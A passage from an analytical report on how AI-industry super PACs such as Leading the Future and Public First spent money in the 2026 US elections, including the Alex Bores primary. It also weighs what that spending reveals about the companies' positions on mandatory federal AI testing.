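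Meta set up its own committees, which work mainly in state elections. Particle News reported that the company had put $45 million into one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, and $65 million into newer partisan committees, though the two sums may overlap. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) found only $1.9 million of spending by Meta's groups up to 22 June. Money for state candidates is poor evidence of Meta's position on mandatory federal testing.

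The table shows the main federal committees' reported independent expenditures, which are money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. The figures for Think Big, Jobs and Democracy, and Defending Our Values run to 1 December and come from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The other two figures come from Citation Needed's November data.

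| Committee | Network | Whom it backs | Spending | Largest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Democrats | $18.8 million | $8.2 million against Alex Bores |
| American Mission | Leading the Future | Republicans | $16.3 million | About $2.7 million for Darline Graham |
| Building the Future | Leading the Future | Supporters of data centres | $2.5 million | All of it for Darline Graham |
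| Jobs and Democracy | Public First | Democrats | $18.5 million | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |
| Defending Our Values | Public First | Republicans | $7.9 million | $1.5 million for Carlos De La Cruz |

By this count, Leading the Future spent about $38 million and Public First about $26 million. But *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, puts Public First ahead, with more than $63 million by the group's own numbers against at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Which group spent more depends on the count, probably in part because federal election reports don't capture some spending as independent expenditures, such as advertising in state races and transfers to other groups. For example, Public First sent $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, and Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race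 for governor of Florida.

### The contest over Alex Bores

The two networks spent more than a third of their reported money on one House primary, in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier-safety law. Think Big called his legislation "ideological and politically motivated" and spent $8.2 million against him, while Jobs and Democracy spent $15 million supporting him.

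AI rules were the reason for the spending, but Think Big's advertisements also attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration agency ICE. A voter who saw only the advertisements about Palantir could have thought the campaign was about deportations. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's donors.

Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher by 35 percent to 39 percent, although the side backing him spent more, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which relays a CNBC report. The race shows lawmakers that writing an AI law can attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising, as well as a great deal of help. It doesn't show that the attacks decided the result, because voters had other reasons to choose between the two men. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project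 thought the aim was intimidation, saying the network wanted lawmakers to avoid "sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays *Wired*.

Bores's RAISE Act is a state law that requires no government tests, so the contest was not a vote on federal testing. A donor could oppose the act and still want Congress to require tests, provided that Congress also overrode state AI laws.

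The networks also backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district, but with less money. Think Big spent about $310,000 supporting Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, in his primary. Defending Our Values spent $857,000 supporting Scott Singer, a Republican, and $740,000 against one of his primary opponents. Moskowitz kept his seat in November.

### Personal gifts and company positions

OpenAI was not among Leading the Future's disclosed donors, although news reports often called the contest a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic. The Brockmans made their gifts in their own names on 12 September 2025, about nine months before OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing. The gifts were consistent with OpenAI's request at the time for voluntary testing and preemption of state laws, but by the summer of 2026 they were a poor indication of the company's position.

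According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), both AI companies stressed their independence from the political groups, but OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future. After the Bores race, many OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's support for the group, and he backed out of a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, an investor who had given Think Big $500,000, said in October that he would not donate again.

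Andreessen Horowitz's contributions can reasonably be treated as the firm's own political spending, although trackers list them as personal gifts from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The FEC filing shows that A16Z Capital Management, LLC, paid the $25 million in February, and it attributes half to each founder. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) counts the full $50 million as corporate money. The network's demand for one national framework also matches the firm's federal roadmap.

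Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million as a company, but a spokesperson told Transformer that the money could not go towards influencing federal elections (*Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*). The restriction may have made less difference than it suggests, because if the gift covered the nonprofit's work on public education, Public First Action could use more of its other money for elections. By 30 September, Public First Action had supplied about $23 million of the $29 million that Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values had together raised. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot tell whose money that was.

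Anthropic's staff did not face that restriction when giving to the super PACs. Dario Amodei donated $1 million to the Public First super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Citation Needed's *Public First* traced about $3.2 million in gifts to people who worked at Anthropic. Amodei's donation is consistent with what he and the company have said about binding rules. But employees do not always agree with their employers. A worker at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, for example, gave $50,000 to each of Public First's two candidate committees.

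Employees also gave directly to candidates, who can spend that money as they choose. By the end of March, Anthropic employees had made 302 such donations worth more than $880,000, and OpenAI employees had made 162 worth more than $300,000, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Many of OpenAI's largest donors appeared to work in areas related to AI safety, so their donations are better evidence of disagreement inside the company than of its policy.

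### What the funded candidates support

Some candidates held views on testing that conflicted with those of the people who paid for their advertisements.

| Candidate | Support | What the candidate has backed |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte, Republican | Leading the Future, as part of $750,000 for House primaries in two states | The FRONTIER Act, with outside audits, emergency orders and preemption |
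| Yvette Clarke, Democrat | Think Big, $290,000 | The AI Civil Rights Act, with independent audits of algorithms and room for stricter state laws |
| Ben McAdams, Democrat | Think Big, $1.1 million | Federal "guardrails" to make AI development careful and transparent |
| Jimmy Panetta, Democrat | Think Big, $600,000 | Federal law that preserves innovation and competitiveness |
| Celeste Maloy, Republican | Defending Our Values, $1 million | A bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks |
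| Valerie Foushee, Democrat | Jobs and Democracy, $1.6 million | Federal transparency, accountability and technical standards |

Leading the Future praised Obernolte as a proven legislative champion, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*, and supported him in his 2 June primary. Two days after the vote, he released a draft that included audits and later became the FRONTIER Act. The donors may not have seen the draft when they backed him, but they knew he wanted a national law that displaced state rules. That seems to have mattered more to them than whether the law would also bind developers.

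Think Big may have supported Clarke because it wanted a good relationship with an influential member. She sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles much of the AI legislation. Neither preemption nor a shared view of audits explains its spending on her.

Public First's choices matched its stated aims more closely, though few concerned testing frontier models, and Maloy's bill comes closest to doing so. Birnbaum reported in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that the group's first advertisements praised Senator Marsha Blackburn for her work on children's online safety and Senator Pete Ricketts for supporting limits on chip exports. Blackburn had also proposed a federal evaluation program for advanced AI, but the campaign focused on children.

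Both networks supported Kevin Hern, a Republican running for the Senate in Oklahoma. Defending Our Values spent about $808,000 on him. The FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows that American Mission had spent $220,617 by 9 June. At least one of the networks probably backed him for a reason other than agreement with its policy, such as access to a likely winner. An endorsement by either network therefore can't establish how a candidate would vote on a testing bill.

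### What the spending can show

Voters learn little about AI testing from the advertisements themselves. The Los Angeles Times quoted one for Maloy that relied on praise from President Trump, and another that presented Representative Val Hoyle of Oregon as an opponent of drug companies and a defender of local jobs. Advertising on popular subjects is a sensible way to elect an ally, but it gives the winner no mandate on testing.

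Campaign reports list the committee, the candidate and the amount, but not the policy a donor hopes to get. They also may not show who did the work a committee paid for. The Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleged in a complaint to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission were routing virtually all their payments through shell companies.

Lobbying reports list the bills a client lobbied on but not whether the client supported them, so a company that listed the FRONTIER Act might have been trying to pass it, defeat it or change its preemption clause. Only a public statement or the company's proposed amendments would show its aim.

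Victories are also a poor measure of influence. Candidates backed by Leading the Future had won 41 of 48 races, with two undecided, when Bloomberg counted, while ten of Public First's 17 won. Leading the Future had given to many candidates in safe seats, and some of the candidates on whom it took bigger risks lost. According to Citation Needed, the network spent $5.2 million on Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in heavily Republican South Carolina. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that two House candidates whom American Mission had supported with more than $500,000 also lost.

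The networks also spent most of their money in primaries, where few people vote and advertising can help little-known candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The Intercept concluded that the industry had pulled back once the public's hostility to data centres and AI became clear.

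That hostility may limit what donors can get from the new Congress. In a CNBC survey, 52 percent of registered voters said companies should pause advanced AI development until Congress passes rules, and 32 percent disagreed. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending. But the survey measured support for a pause, not for a testing law, and many voters' anger concerned data centres, so a member could respond by restricting construction and never vote to require model evaluations.

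Leading the Future's money may be more useful for stopping a bill than for passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the Democrats will be four short. A few of the senators it backed could block a testing bill without rejecting testing outright, by insisting on preemption that most Democrats refuse to accept.
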